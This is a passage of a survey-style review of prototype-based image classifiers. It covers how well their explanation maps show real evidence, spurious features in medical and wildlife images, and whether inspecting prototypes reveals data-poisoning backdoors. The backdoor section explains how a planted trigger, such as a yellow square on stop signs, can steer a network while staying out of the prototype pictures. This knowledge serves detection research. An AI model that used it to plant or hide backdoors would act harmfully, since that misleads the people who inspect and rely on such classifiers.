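| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cropped birds | 39% | 37% | 31% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 46% | 34% | 31% |
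| ProtoTree (ResNet50), birds | 98% | 91% | 77% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), cars | 96% | 88% | 75% |

The enlarged map did worst in every row. On ProtoTree, covering the pixels it highlighted had almost no effect. The gap was small for cropped images of birds, probably because the bird fills so much of the frame that even a poor map overlaps it.

The rows are harder to compare because the two networks convert distance into similarity differently. A prototype matches its own photograph exactly, so the distance starts at zero. If covering some pixels raises the squared distance to 0.1, ProtoPNet's similarity drops from 9.21 to 2.40, or 26% of the original. ProtoTree's similarity, e^(−d²), drops only to 90%. ProtoTree's high figures therefore don't prove that its pictures are that much worse.

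### Missed faults and false alarms

In 2023, Xu-Darme and colleagues also checked whether the pictures showed the bird at all. Using the bird outlines that came with the photographs, they counted a picture as background if less than 5% of its most important pixels fell inside the outline. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to be background, compared with 0.5%, or a single prototype, with PRP. For the matching regions in test images, the figures were 51.9% and 0.5%.

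An inspector who trusted the enlarged maps would have concluded that a third of the prototypes relied on branches and sky, and might have deleted them or rejected a sound network. In one example, ProtoTree seems to compare only tree branches when it is also using the bird. These false alarms would also make it harder to spot the prototypes that do depend on the background. Some prototypes still appeared to do so with PRP. In 2023, the share of background prototypes for ProtoPNet with VGG19 was 15.4% with enlarged maps and 10% with PRP.

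The horse photograph illustrates the opposite error, missing a fault because the box is too coarse to show it. A picture can also make a fault look smaller than it is. In the enlarged maps for the 2021 stop-sign network, the yellow square seemed to appear in only two of the ten prototypes, but PRP showed traces of it in all ten.

Schlinge and colleagues chose PRP over enlarged maps for their 2025 comparison of prototype networks, partly because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' results. *ProtoMask* (2025), which uses segmentation masks to guide prototype learning, describes a ProtoPNet picture so diffuse that the researchers could not tell whether the drawing method was imprecise or the prototype had learned something equally diffuse.

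### Influence from outside the box

A better way of drawing the picture cannot help much if a prototype's similarity depends on pixels all over the image. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They took the prototype that responded most strongly to each test photograph and drew its box using the top 10% of values. They then altered only pixels outside the box, searching for small changes that would lower the similarity. If the box contained all the evidence, the similarity would not change.

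In these 2023 tests, ProtoPNet lost 23.7% of the similarity on average, and its accuracy on birds fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The box also moved by 24%, where 0% means no change and 100% means no overlap. ProtoTree lost only 6.5% of its similarity, but its accuracy fell by 12.1 points. With VGG16, which has smaller receptive fields than the ResNet34 in the main test, ProtoPNet lost only 7% of the similarity. These are worst cases, because the researchers looked for the most damaging changes. The tests show that pixels outside the box can determine a model's classification, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

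Changes to training can reduce the problem. In 2023, Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise to make the network rely less on distant context. This alone cut ProtoPNet's loss of similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its ordinary accuracy to 78.6%. They also penalized any difference between the activation map of the full photograph and that of a copy showing only the highlighted region. Using both methods cut the loss of similarity to 1.7%, but the penalty made training about 40% slower.

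Carmichael and colleagues instead limited what a cell can depend on. Their network, PixPNet, uses shorter stacks of layers with smaller receptive fields. To draw a prototype, it marks the matching cell's entire receptive field, so nothing outside the marked area can have affected the match. In 2023, a version whose receptive fields averaged 9.7% of the image classified 75.3% of uncropped birds correctly, while a version whose fields averaged 70.4% of the image classified 80.1% correctly. The smaller field has about the area of a 70-by-70-pixel square, which is large enough to hold both a watermark and the grass around it but excludes the rest of the photograph.

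### Prototypes in vision transformers

Newer prototype networks often use vision transformers, whose patches exchange information from the first layer on. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two bird photographs for which a ProtoPNet built on a transformer mostly highlighted scattered parts of the background. We can't tell from the maps alone whether the network used the background itself or information about the bird that had moved into the background patches.

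Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested this in *Keeping Parts Honest* by running each highlighted region through the network with all the other patches removed. If the region contained the evidence, accuracy should stay high. On the 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to chance, for ProtoViT. Part of the fall could be because the networks had not been trained on isolated regions, so the researchers retrained the last layers on them. This raised accuracy to only 54.3% for ProtoPNet and 15.4% for ProtoViT.

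Tomczyk and colleagues also covered each region with a uniform colour and measured how much of the region's evidence remained. ProtoPNet kept 83.7% and ProtoViT 82.5%. They conclude that most of this evidence comes from the rest of the image. That fits ProtoPNet, whose evidence changed by 49% when they covered everything except the region. ProtoViT's evidence changed by only 9.8%, so covering either part of the image had little effect on its score. A score with a high baseline would behave this way even with little leakage from the rest of the image, so the share of evidence kept is a weak measure by itself.

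The most useful of their measures for an inspector is the rank correlation between the contribution a network assigns to each region and the effect of removing that region. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. ProtoPNet scored 0.17 and ProtoViT 0.11. In such networks, a watermark could well raise the score of a prototype whose picture shows a throat.

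Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, scored 0.94. It divides the animal into six parts and processes each one separately, then adds terms for pairs of parts, so that no term depends on pixels outside the part or pair it describes. It classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same network with unrestricted exchange between patches. However, IsoPartFormer first crops each photograph to the object and assigns only the object's patches to parts. A watermark in the corner of a horse photograph would normally not reach the classifier, so the network would not rely on it, but the inspector would not learn that the training data contained it. A sticker on a stop sign would still reach the classifier because it is on the object.

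## Spurious features found by inspecting prototypes

By inspecting prototypes, researchers have found spurious features ranging from hospital text on X-rays to the habitat behind a gazelle. In the best-measured cases, though, they already knew or suspected what they would find. Inspecting a prototype also doesn't show how much the network depends on a feature. To measure that, researchers have to change the test images so that the feature no longer predicts the correct answer.

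### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Many chest X-rays carry printed text, such as a time, an orientation or details of the patient and ward. Like the metal token in the earlier pneumonia example, this text can show which hospital an X-ray came from. *Demonstrating the risk of imbalanced datasets in Chest x-ray image-based diagnostics* (2022) aims to measure when networks use such clues. Gautam and colleagues took X-rays from two public collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, and treated each collection as one hospital.

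Gautam and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of 11 training sets, all with 1,099 images with pneumonia and 1,099 without. At one extreme, all the pneumonia images came from CheXpert and all the others from ChestX-ray14. The mix then shifted in steps of 10 percentage points until the sources were reversed. In the 90–10 set, ChestX-ray14 supplied 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the others. Each hospital always supplied half of the images overall, so only the pairing of hospital and diagnosis changed.

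They tested every network on three sets of X-rays. In the first, all the pneumonia images came from ChestX-ray14 and all the others came from CheXpert. The second reversed this, and the third took half of each class from each dataset. The table shows what three hypothetical networks would score after training on data in which each class came from a single dataset.

| Network | Hospitals paired as in training | Pairing reversed | Balanced |
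|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recognises only the hospital | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recognises pneumonia equally well at both hospitals | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The balanced score is roughly the average of the other two, so a network that guesses can get about the same balanced score as one that has learned to recognise the hospital perfectly.

In Gautam and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the networks trained at the two extremes behaved like the hospital detector in the table, scoring nearly 100% when the pairing matched their training, nearly 0% when it was reversed, and about 50% on the balanced set. The highest score on the balanced set, 63.89%, came from the network trained on balanced data, and even a slight imbalance in the training data lowered the score noticeably. Gautam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an easier task, separating X-rays with any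 abnormality from those with none. The network trained on balanced data reached 73.01%. The other networks still used the hospital, although less than in the pneumonia task.

In 2022, Gautam and colleagues used relevance propagation to visualize the prototypes and overlaid the resulting maps for each class. With balanced training, the maps concentrated on the centre of the chest. Text annotations began to appear in the maps at a 60–40 mix. One "no pneumonia" prototype in the 90–10 network responded to several kinds of text from CheXpert, which makes sense because CheXpert had supplied 90% of that network's images without pneumonia.

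The test scores show that the networks relied on differences between the two hospitals' X-rays, but they don't show which differences. These could include contrast, equipment and patients as well as the text. The maps highlight the text but don't measure how much it contributed. Gautam and colleagues could have tested this by covering the text, or by pasting one hospital's text onto the other's X-rays. Without such a test, their conclusion that the most extreme networks used only the annotations goes further than the evidence. The maps also only confirmed a fault the researchers already suspected, since they had built the imbalance themselves to see whether a network would exploit it.

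Inspecting prototypes came closer to discovering a spurious feature in a 2022 network trained on balanced data, where a "no pneumonia" prototype seemed to respond to chest tubes. Some images without pneumonia showed other diseases, including collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. The network could therefore treat a missing tube as a sign of pneumonia. Balancing the data by hospital doesn't fix this, because the tubes are associated with collapsed lungs rather than with a particular hospital.

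The evidence for the tubes is weaker, however. Gautam and colleagues didn't test X-rays with the tubes removed, and the maps were least reliable for the balanced network. In 2022, they replaced the lower-ranked half of the pixels with noise, and the prototypes' similarity fell by an average of 48% for the balanced network, compared with 10% and 13% for the networks at the extremes. The noise itself may have caused some of that drop, but the balanced network probably used a lot of information that its maps missed.

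### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

In ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, about half of the images of benign lesions include a coloured patch for colour calibration, but none of the images of malignant lesions do. Because of this well-documented flaw, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) chose ISIC for *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, to test whether PIP-Net would learn the patch and whether they could stop the model from using it.

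Nauta and colleagues identified the patch prototypes with a program rather than by eye. They used outlines of the coloured patches that earlier researchers had drawn on the photographs, and counted a prototype as a patch prototype if at least 20% of the places where it occurred overlapped an outline. They found 43 in 2023. They suggest that a person could have picked these out by hand, because the network used only 119 prototypes (113 by another count in the same paper), but they didn't try it.

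Next they pasted coloured patches into photographs of malignant lesions. They also switched off the patch prototypes by setting their weights to zero, without retraining the network. The table gives the share of images the network classified correctly in these 2023 tests.

| Test images | Original network | Patch prototypes switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary test images | 94.1% | 93.5% |
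| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, without a patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Pasting a patch onto images of malignant lesions made the original network classify most of them as benign. Disabling the patch prototypes removed their contribution to the benign score, so the lesion could again determine the classification.

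Switching off the prototypes changed overall accuracy on the ordinary test images by 0.6 percentage points. The network still classified almost all benign photographs with a patch correctly, because the lesion alone gave it enough evidence. But the average number of prototypes in the explanation for such a photograph fell from 13.6 to 2.6 in 2023, so the patch had supplied most of the explanation even though the network didn't need it to get the answer right. Someone who checked only whether these photographs were classified correctly could have concluded that the patch hardly mattered.

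The network's dependence on the patch becomes visible only when the patch and the lesion indicate different classes. ISIC has no malignant lesions with a patch, so Nauta and colleagues had to make some. Unlike a picture, a changed test set shows what the network does when the two cues conflict.

On images without patches, switching off the 43 prototypes raised accuracy on malignant lesions and lowered it on benign ones. Some of these prototypes must therefore have been responding to something other than patches and adding points for "benign". The 20% rule allows this, since most of a prototype's matches can lie outside the outlines.

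### Unexpected findings in bone X-rays

Nauta and colleagues also trained PIP-Net on a public collection of bone X-rays and on hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. They had no list of known flaws for these images, so they looked through the prototypes and consulted a trauma surgeon.

The clearest discovery came from hip X-rays. In 2023, 20 of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture responded only to one type of view. Emergency staff take this view when a patient can't move, and immobile patients often have a broken hip. The edge of the bed is visible in some of the images. The network's reliance on the type of view was not apparent from its accuracy, which was 94.0% that year.

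When Nauta and colleagues switched off these prototypes, the network gave zero points to both classes for about half of the images with that view. They concluded that it had judged those images by the view alone. But a broken hip may look different from this angle, so a prototype that detects a real fracture from this angle would also respond only to this view, and switching it off would also leave zero points. X-rays of unbroken hips taken from the same angle would help distinguish these explanations, because a network that relies on the view should call many of them fractures.

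Other findings concerned the data more than the network. A prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints from follow-up visits, which the researchers had meant to exclude. Through a prototype for metal implants in the hand, they found an X-ray wrongly labelled normal. Such errors need correcting whether or not the network relies on them, so there is no need to test whether it does.

PIP-Net learns prototypes before it uses the labels. In 2023, one of these prototypes revealed text in the corner of a few hip X-rays. Such a prototype may end up with a weight of zero for every class, so that it shows a feature of the images that doesn't directly affect the classifier's scores. Rotated text in the public bone collection was more worrying, because its prototype raised the score for "normal".

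Some prototypes were hard to judge even with a surgeon's help. The most important prototype for hip fractures in 2023 sat at the joint between the thigh bone and the pelvis, but the break was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it might detect arthritis or bone loss, which, like fractures, become more common with age. Those are plausible signs of risk, but a doctor checking whether a particular hip is broken might still call the prototype a shortcut.

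### Gazelles, tuberculosis and a prototype nobody could remove

A more recent example outside medicine comes from wildlife photographs. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* describes a network that tells male from female gazelles in pictures from automatic cameras. Most of its influential prototypes showed horns, necks or bodies, but three showed habitat. The background can help predict an animal's sex because males and females behave differently, and the placement of the cameras adds to the difference. The habitat prototypes appeared even though the researchers had tried to use only patches showing the animal.

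The researchers removed the three prototypes and retrained briefly. The average F1 score for the two sexes, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, fell from 0.878 to 0.874, while accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.2%. With 240 test photographs, each change amounts to about one animal. The researchers took these small changes as evidence that the network relied on anatomy rather than habitat.

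The skin photographs show why that conclusion is premature, since accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed there either. The gazelle test was somewhat harder, because its photographs came from eight cameras that had supplied no training images. A network that had merely memorised the view from each camera would have done badly. But the same kinds of habitat could appear at the new cameras, so a better test would compare males and females photographed against the same background.

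In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) had a doctor inspect the prototypes in their chest X-ray network. Each prototype illustrates a named finding, such as fluid in the lung, and the doctor discarded 14 of the 1,400 that seemed irrelevant. The F1 score then dropped from 94.4 to 94.0 out of 100, but the network's strongest match for tuberculosis fell inside the marked area of disease 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%.

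Removing 1% of the prototypes could have such a large effect because the measure considers only the prototype that contributed most to each answer, and a few bad prototypes may often have ranked first. Huy and colleagues say the result hints that shortcuts contributed to the original network's slightly better score. That is a fair reading, but a match outside the marked area isn't always a shortcut, because a latent patch can contain information from elsewhere in the image. The original ProtoPNet design reached an F1 score of 94.1 on the same X-rays, while its strongest match fell inside the marked area only 8.8% of the time.

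Removing a suspicious prototype can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, examined a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. They aren't dermatologists, but they judged that ten either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Their software, which searches for other weightings of the prototypes that fit the data about equally well, warned that removing the tenth would seriously hurt performance. When they removed it anyway, along with the others, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

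So the network depended heavily on a prototype that seemed to show something other than the lesion. The prototype might represent a strong spurious feature, or it might respond to the lesion despite a misleading picture. The drop in accuracy fits both explanations, because the test photographs could contain the same spurious feature as the training photographs.

### Features that don't matter and dependence that doesn't show

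A feature can also correlate with a class in the training data without the network learning to rely on it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested this by planting an accompanying sound in the recordings for each of five classes, such as wind for birds, and evaluating the same classifier with and without the planted sound. Performance dropped significantly without it for four of the five pairs. There was no evidence of a shortcut for the fifth pair, dogs and clocks. Searching only the training data for correlations would have turned up all five.

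A network can still depend on a feature after people have removed every prototype in which they noticed it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, trained PIP-Net on image collections with known spurious features and measured its accuracy separately for different groups of test images. On MetaShift, one of these collections, it classified 80.9% of the images correctly on average but only 52.4% in the worst group. After six people removed the prototypes they considered spurious, accuracy in the worst group rose only to 55.0%.

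Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the remaining prototypes may still carry some of the same information, or that the network never learned enough about the right features. Le and colleagues warn that a displayed prototype doesn't necessarily explain the prediction. They recommend removing the matching region from the image to see whether the prediction changes, and testing separately whether clinicians find the explanation useful.

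## Whether inspecting prototypes reveals a backdoor

Inspecting prototypes can reveal a backdoor, but only if some of the inspector's pictures contain the trigger. Watermarks and hospital text appear in ordinary photographs and X-rays, so someone who looks at enough of them will probably find the fault. But an attacker decides where a backdoor's trigger appears. According to *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, an article from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise it would disrupt the model's usual work and make people suspicious.

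### When a trigger can appear among the prototypes

ProtoPNet's projection step takes each class's prototypes from training images with that class's label. If an attacker labels an image of a stop sign with a yellow square on it "speed limit", that image can therefore supply a speed-limit prototype. An inspector might then find a stop sign among the pictures of speed-limit signs, which would be easy to notice.

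Training also encourages the network to use the square. The cluster loss pulls at least one patch of every poisoned photograph towards a speed-limit prototype. Most patches in these photographs show an ordinary stop sign, and the separation loss pushes similar patches in correctly labelled photographs away from the speed-limit prototypes. The square appears only in the poisoned photographs, so the separation loss does not push it away from those prototypes.

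But the prototype's picture may not show the square, as with the throat in the earlier example. Training can reduce the loss by moving a prototype towards the latent patch that contains the square, in which case projection will probably choose a poisoned photograph. It can also reduce the loss by adjusting the convolutional layers until the square produces nearly the same latent patch as part of a real speed-limit sign, and projection may then choose a clean photograph.

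Suppose that before projection a prototype is at a squared distance of 0.02 from a patch of a real speed-limit sign and 0.03 from a patch with the square. Projection moves the prototype to the real sign's patch because it is closer, so the inspector sees part of a number. The two patches are at most √0.02 + √0.03, or about 0.315, apart, so the squared distance between them is at most 0.099. By ProtoPNet's formula, the patch with the square then scores at least 2.40 on a prototype whose picture shows only a number.

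For inspection to reveal a trigger, the trigger must also be in a particular part of the image. A box or a map can mark a sticker, because the sticker affects some regions much more than others. A change to the whole photograph, such as a shift in colour, affects every latent patch. A prototype could come from a photograph with that change, but its picture would only show part of a sign in slightly different colours. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) suggest rotation, colour temperature and sharpness as triggers for future study.

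Finally, displaying a prototype as an image requires the training photograph it came from. Someone who receives a network without its training data can only run other images through it and see which patches are closest to the prototype. If those images are all clean, none of them can show the trigger, even if the prototype is an exact copy of a latent patch that contained it. Clean images also can't show the trigger when their patches are used to illustrate PIP-Net's prototypes.

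For this reason, Baniecki and Biecek conclude that global inspection cannot immediately show whether a backdoor exists. They assume that the projection or display images contain no triggers. This holds for many buyers, but not for an owner who trained a ProtoPNet on poisoned photographs and still has them. Organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors.

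A buyer with only clean images might still notice a prototype that none of those images closely match. That would be a reason to ask for the training data, but it wouldn't show what the trigger looks like.

### Starting from a suspicious prediction

Local inspection can expose a trigger that is missing from the prototypes' pictures. If the input contains the trigger, the inspector can see which prototypes contributed to the answer and which part of the input matched them. In the numerical example, the prototype's picture shows a number, but a good map of the new image would highlight the yellow square, and that mismatch would be a warning.

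| Images the inspector has | Looking through all the prototypes | Looking at one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Cannot show the trigger | Cannot show the trigger |
| Training images, some of them poisoned | Can show it if a prototype came from a poisoned image or is displayed with one | Can show it if the inspector picks a poisoned image |
| An image that set off the backdoor | Can show it if the inspector adds this image to the display set | Can show which part of the image produced the match |

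The last row usually describes an investigation after a failure, such as a car driving past a stop sign with a sticker on it. Before a network is put into use, the attacker may be the only person who has an image with the trigger, unless the poisoned training data is still available. Local inspection is therefore better for explaining a failure than for certifying that a network has no backdoor.

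An automatic warning about unfamiliar inputs would help an inspector choose which predictions to examine. PIP-Net's designers reported in 2023 that it could abstain on unfamiliar images, but Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce this. Their networks for skin photographs and bone X-rays classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, and never abstained on unfamiliar images. A network that treats a bird photograph as familiar is unlikely to flag a real skin photograph because of a small mark in one corner.

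### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gautam and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2021, using a ProtoPNet trained on poisoned photographs. IARPA's introductory page for its research programme *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* uses the same example, in which stop signs with yellow squares are labelled as speed-limit signs.

The photographs came from videos filmed from a moving car. They showed 47 kinds of American traffic sign, which the researchers grouped into five classes: restriction, speed limit, stop, warning and yield. The researchers poisoned 15% of the 1,392 stop signs in the training data, or about 209, by adding a yellow square resembling a sticky note and changing the label to "speed limit". Each class had ten prototypes.

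The backdoor worked. In 2021, the network correctly classified 96.0% of clean stop signs but only 1.0% of stop signs with the square. It classified most of the rest as speed-limit signs.

ProtoPNet's own enlarged activation maps from 2021 suggested that only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes had learned the square and that the other nine represented ordinary speed-limit signs. The PRP maps, which trace similarity back to the pixels, showed that almost all ten responded to the square, including those that represented real speed-limit signs.

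A test of the classifier was consistent with the PRP maps. Gautam and colleagues (2021) removed the one suspicious prototype, but accuracy on stop signs with the square rose only from 1.0% to 6.5%, so the remaining prototypes were enough to keep the backdoor working. The network had probably learned to treat the square as similar to parts of real speed-limit signs, which the architecture allows.

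The enlarged maps were badly misleading about how far the fault had spread, but an inspector might still have discovered the backdoor from them. A single prototype with a yellow square is enough reason to check the training data, where a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an obvious error. Removing the backdoor is harder because it requires knowing every prototype involved.

The experiment doesn't show how often people would notice that clue. Gautam and colleagues planted the square themselves, so they knew what to look for. They also used a conspicuous trigger and a fairly large number of poisoned photographs (209). The cluster loss is an average over all the training images, so with only 20 poisoned photographs there would be much less pressure to give the square its own prototype.

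### Grouping the training images by their maps

Because the trigger had affected nearly all the prototypes, Gautam and colleagues proposed removing the poisoned photographs from the data instead, using the prototypes to find them. For each training image labelled "speed limit", they computed ten PRP maps, one for each speed-limit prototype, and reduced each to 80 by 80 pixels. Two photographs with yellow squares should produce similar maps for several prototypes, even if the signs or backgrounds differ.

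Their most reliable grouping method, Co-Reg, compares the maps of every pair of images separately for each prototype, then arranges the images so that those with similar maps are close together. This produces ten arrangements of the same images. Co-Reg then adjusts the arrangements to agree as closely as possible and divides the images into two groups. A chance resemblance in one prototype's maps has little effect if it doesn't appear in the maps of the other nine.

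The researchers compared this with SpRAy, an earlier method that groups images using a single post hoc map for each. They also gave SpRAy the ten PRP maps joined end to end. They scored the results using F1:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For the backdoor, TP is the number of poisoned images in the group identified as poisoned, FP is the number of clean images in that group, and FN is the number of poisoned images outside it. Accuracy can be misleading because most of the images are clean. In the 2021 backdoor test, SpRAy with the joined maps sorted 80.2% of the images correctly but had an F1 of 0.02, because it found almost none of the poisoned ones.

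The table gives the average F1 scores from the repeated runs that Gautam and colleagues published in 2023. The first two rows are for spurious features, where the stop signs with squares kept their correct labels.

| Training images with a yellow square | SpRAy, one map | SpRAy, ten maps joined | Co-Reg, ten maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of stop signs, labelled "stop" | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 20% of stop signs, labelled "stop" | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
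| 15% of stop signs, labelled "speed limit" | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

In the backdoor test, SpRAy did little better with ten joined maps than with one, so Co-Reg's advantage seems to come from how it combines the maps. The size of that advantage is uncertain. Co-Reg's F1 was 0.98 in both the 2021 preprint and the 2023 article, but the F1 for SpRAy with one map was 0.91 in the preprint and averaged 0.21 in the article, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The article's text still quotes 0.91.

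Accuracy also depends on the grouping method. In the 2023 backdoor test, Co-Reg sorted 99.4% of the images correctly, while CoMVC, which uses a neural network to combine the ten maps, sorted 66.9% correctly.

Even the score of 0.98 may overstate how well the method recognises triggers. The poisoned images were stop signs in a class of speed-limit signs, so Co-Reg could have separated them by shape or lettering without using the yellow square. In the 2023 test, 20% of the stop signs had squares and all were labelled correctly, so the square was the only planted difference. The score there was 0.86, which is probably a better guide to clean-label attacks, although the two tests used different networks and different numbers of altered images.

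A person still has to interpret the groups, because the method divides every class in two, even a clean one, and might simply separate photographs taken in sunshine from those taken in shade. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that manual analysis is needed, and they leave classes with several artifacts for future work. Still, a whole group of stop signs among the speed-limit signs is easier to notice than one odd prototype. The inspector needs the poisoned training data to form these groups, so the method can't help a buyer who has only the finished network.

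### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can identify a trigger without making assumptions. They start from a standard problem in statistics, where most of the data come from a known distribution and an adversary has chosen the rest. If the genuine measurements follow a bell curve, for example, a value far from its center is suspicious. But nobody has a comparable mathematical description of ordinary photographs, so there is no general way to decide which ones an adversary chose.

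Under one definition, a feature is any rule that assigns 1 to images with some property and 0 to all others. "Has cat ears" and "has a yellow square" are both features. To find the poisoned images, a method has to pick out the attacker's rule from all the possible ones, but the definition doesn't distinguish it from the others, and the pixels don't show whether someone added the square on purpose.

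Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2023 using hats as a trigger. The training data contained cats with hats, correctly labelled as cats, and the trained classifier was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. A detector that flags these training images has to treat plausible, correctly labelled pictures as suspicious.

Some features act as triggers even when nobody has altered the data. In 2023, Khaddaj and colleagues showed that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that adding antlers to pictures of other animals makes a classifier more likely to call them deer. The TrojAI programme encountered the same problem. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and write that they make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

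The argument leaves room for detection under suitable assumptions. Some automatic methods assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network, and Gautam and colleagues' grouping makes a similar assumption about the maps. Other methods assume that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

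s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images contain it. The output could be the probability that the model gives to the image's label. Suppose this probability is 40% with ten training images containing a yellow square and 48% with eleven. The strength of the square at k = 10 is then 8 percentage points. One more training image with grass in it would typically change the model much less.

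The reason for this assumption is that an effective trigger must strongly influence the model. If a natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defender has no reason to flag the planted feature first. The method therefore avoids having to guess anyone's intentions, but it may flag a harmless and useful feature.

### What the inspector knows about the class

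A person inspecting prototypes assumes that a sound classifier should rely on things that belong to the class. Automatic methods sometimes use a version of this assumption. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, a network that responds to a trigger behaves unusually because it relies on normally irrelevant features. A program needs a way to measure which features are normally relevant, but a person already knows that a sticky note on a traffic sign has nothing to do with the speed limit.

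This knowledge is most useful when the class has a clear definition, as traffic signs do. It can also help when the trigger is a natural object. In IARPA's example, a model that separates soldiers from civilians has a backdoor that makes it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The patch is an ordinary part of a uniform, so it doesn't look suspicious. But an inspector who found it among the prototypes for "civilian" would know it was evidence for the wrong class.

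Inspection is harder when the suspect feature is a hat on a cat. A prototype that shows a cat's head under a hat could be responding to the ears, so an inspector might accept it as a picture of a cat. If a precise map highlighted only the hat, the inspector could reject the prototype as irrelevant, but still couldn't tell whether an attacker had added the hats or owners had put them on their cats. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust the supplier, but not to someone who only wants to repair the classifier.

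An inspector who knows that deer have antlers would approve an antler prototype, but a network that relies too heavily on antlers can mistake another animal for a deer. A picture of the antlers doesn't show how much weight the network gives them, so the inspector would have to examine the weights or test the network on images that combine antlers with other animals.

Specialised images are also hard to inspect because the inspector may not know what belongs in them. In the hip X-rays described earlier, even consulting a surgeon didn't settle whether one prototype showed a legitimate sign of a fracture. An attacker's mark could be equally ambiguous to someone who doesn't read X-rays professionally.

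### Newer evidence from PIP-Net

The most recent direct evidence on backdoors in prototype networks comes from Baniecki and Biecek (2025), who trained PIP-Nets to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The triggers were small patches in the corners of the images. In one example, a simple backdoor changed the classification of a skin photograph from benign to malignant, and one of the prototypes in the local explanation highlighted the trigger, so an inspector could have seen the cause of the error.

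This supports the case for local inspection, but it is only one example. Baniecki and Biecek don't report how often a simple backdoor was visible this way, or whether people who didn't know about the trigger noticed it.

An attacker can also keep a backdoor from showing in the displayed prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek found this in 2025 with networks in which triggers changed between 75% and 91% of predictions on average. They judged what was visible from example pictures, so these percentages don't measure how often a person would have been fooled. A trigger that appears in an explanation is good evidence of a fault, but an inspector who sees only plausible prototypes can't conclude that the network is safe.

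Two other recent papers have similar names or methods but don't test whether a person can find a planted backdoor by looking at prototypes. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that works automatically on a network's internal activations. Kumar (2025) compared PIP-Net with a detector for adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a classifier, and measured accuracy on patched images.

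The direct evidence consists mainly of Gautam and colleagues' experiment with one trigger on traffic signs and Baniecki and Biecek's work on PIP-Net. In both cases the researchers knew about the backdoor before they looked. A better test would ask people to pick out the backdoored networks from a mixture of clean and backdoored prototype networks, and measure how often they raised false alarms. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun and Agarwal, 2020) reported a user study in which people could easily recognise backdoored classifiers with the help of images generated from the classifiers, but those images weren't prototypes.

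## Whether the model's similarity is the similarity people see

An accurately drawn prototype can still mislead, because the picture doesn't show which property of the patch the network compares. Two bird heads may have nearly the same feature vector because of their shape, colour, or an invisible flaw in the image file. An invisible flaw is the worst case for an inspector, who sees a sensible match and has no reason to investigate.

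### The objection to "this looks like that"

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if the following holds:

two patches look similar to ProtoPNet ⇔ two patches look similar to a person

The double arrow means that patches the network scores as similar should look alike to a person, and patches that look alike to a person should score as similar in the network. The argument is that pointing out a resemblance only tells a person something if the network's measure of similarity has the same basis as their own. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the feature vectors.

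The condition leaves out part of the argument because it covers whether the network and the person match the same patches, but not why. The network can match two patches based on one feature while the person matches them based on another. For someone looking for faults, this is more dangerous than an absurd match, which would at least make them suspicious.

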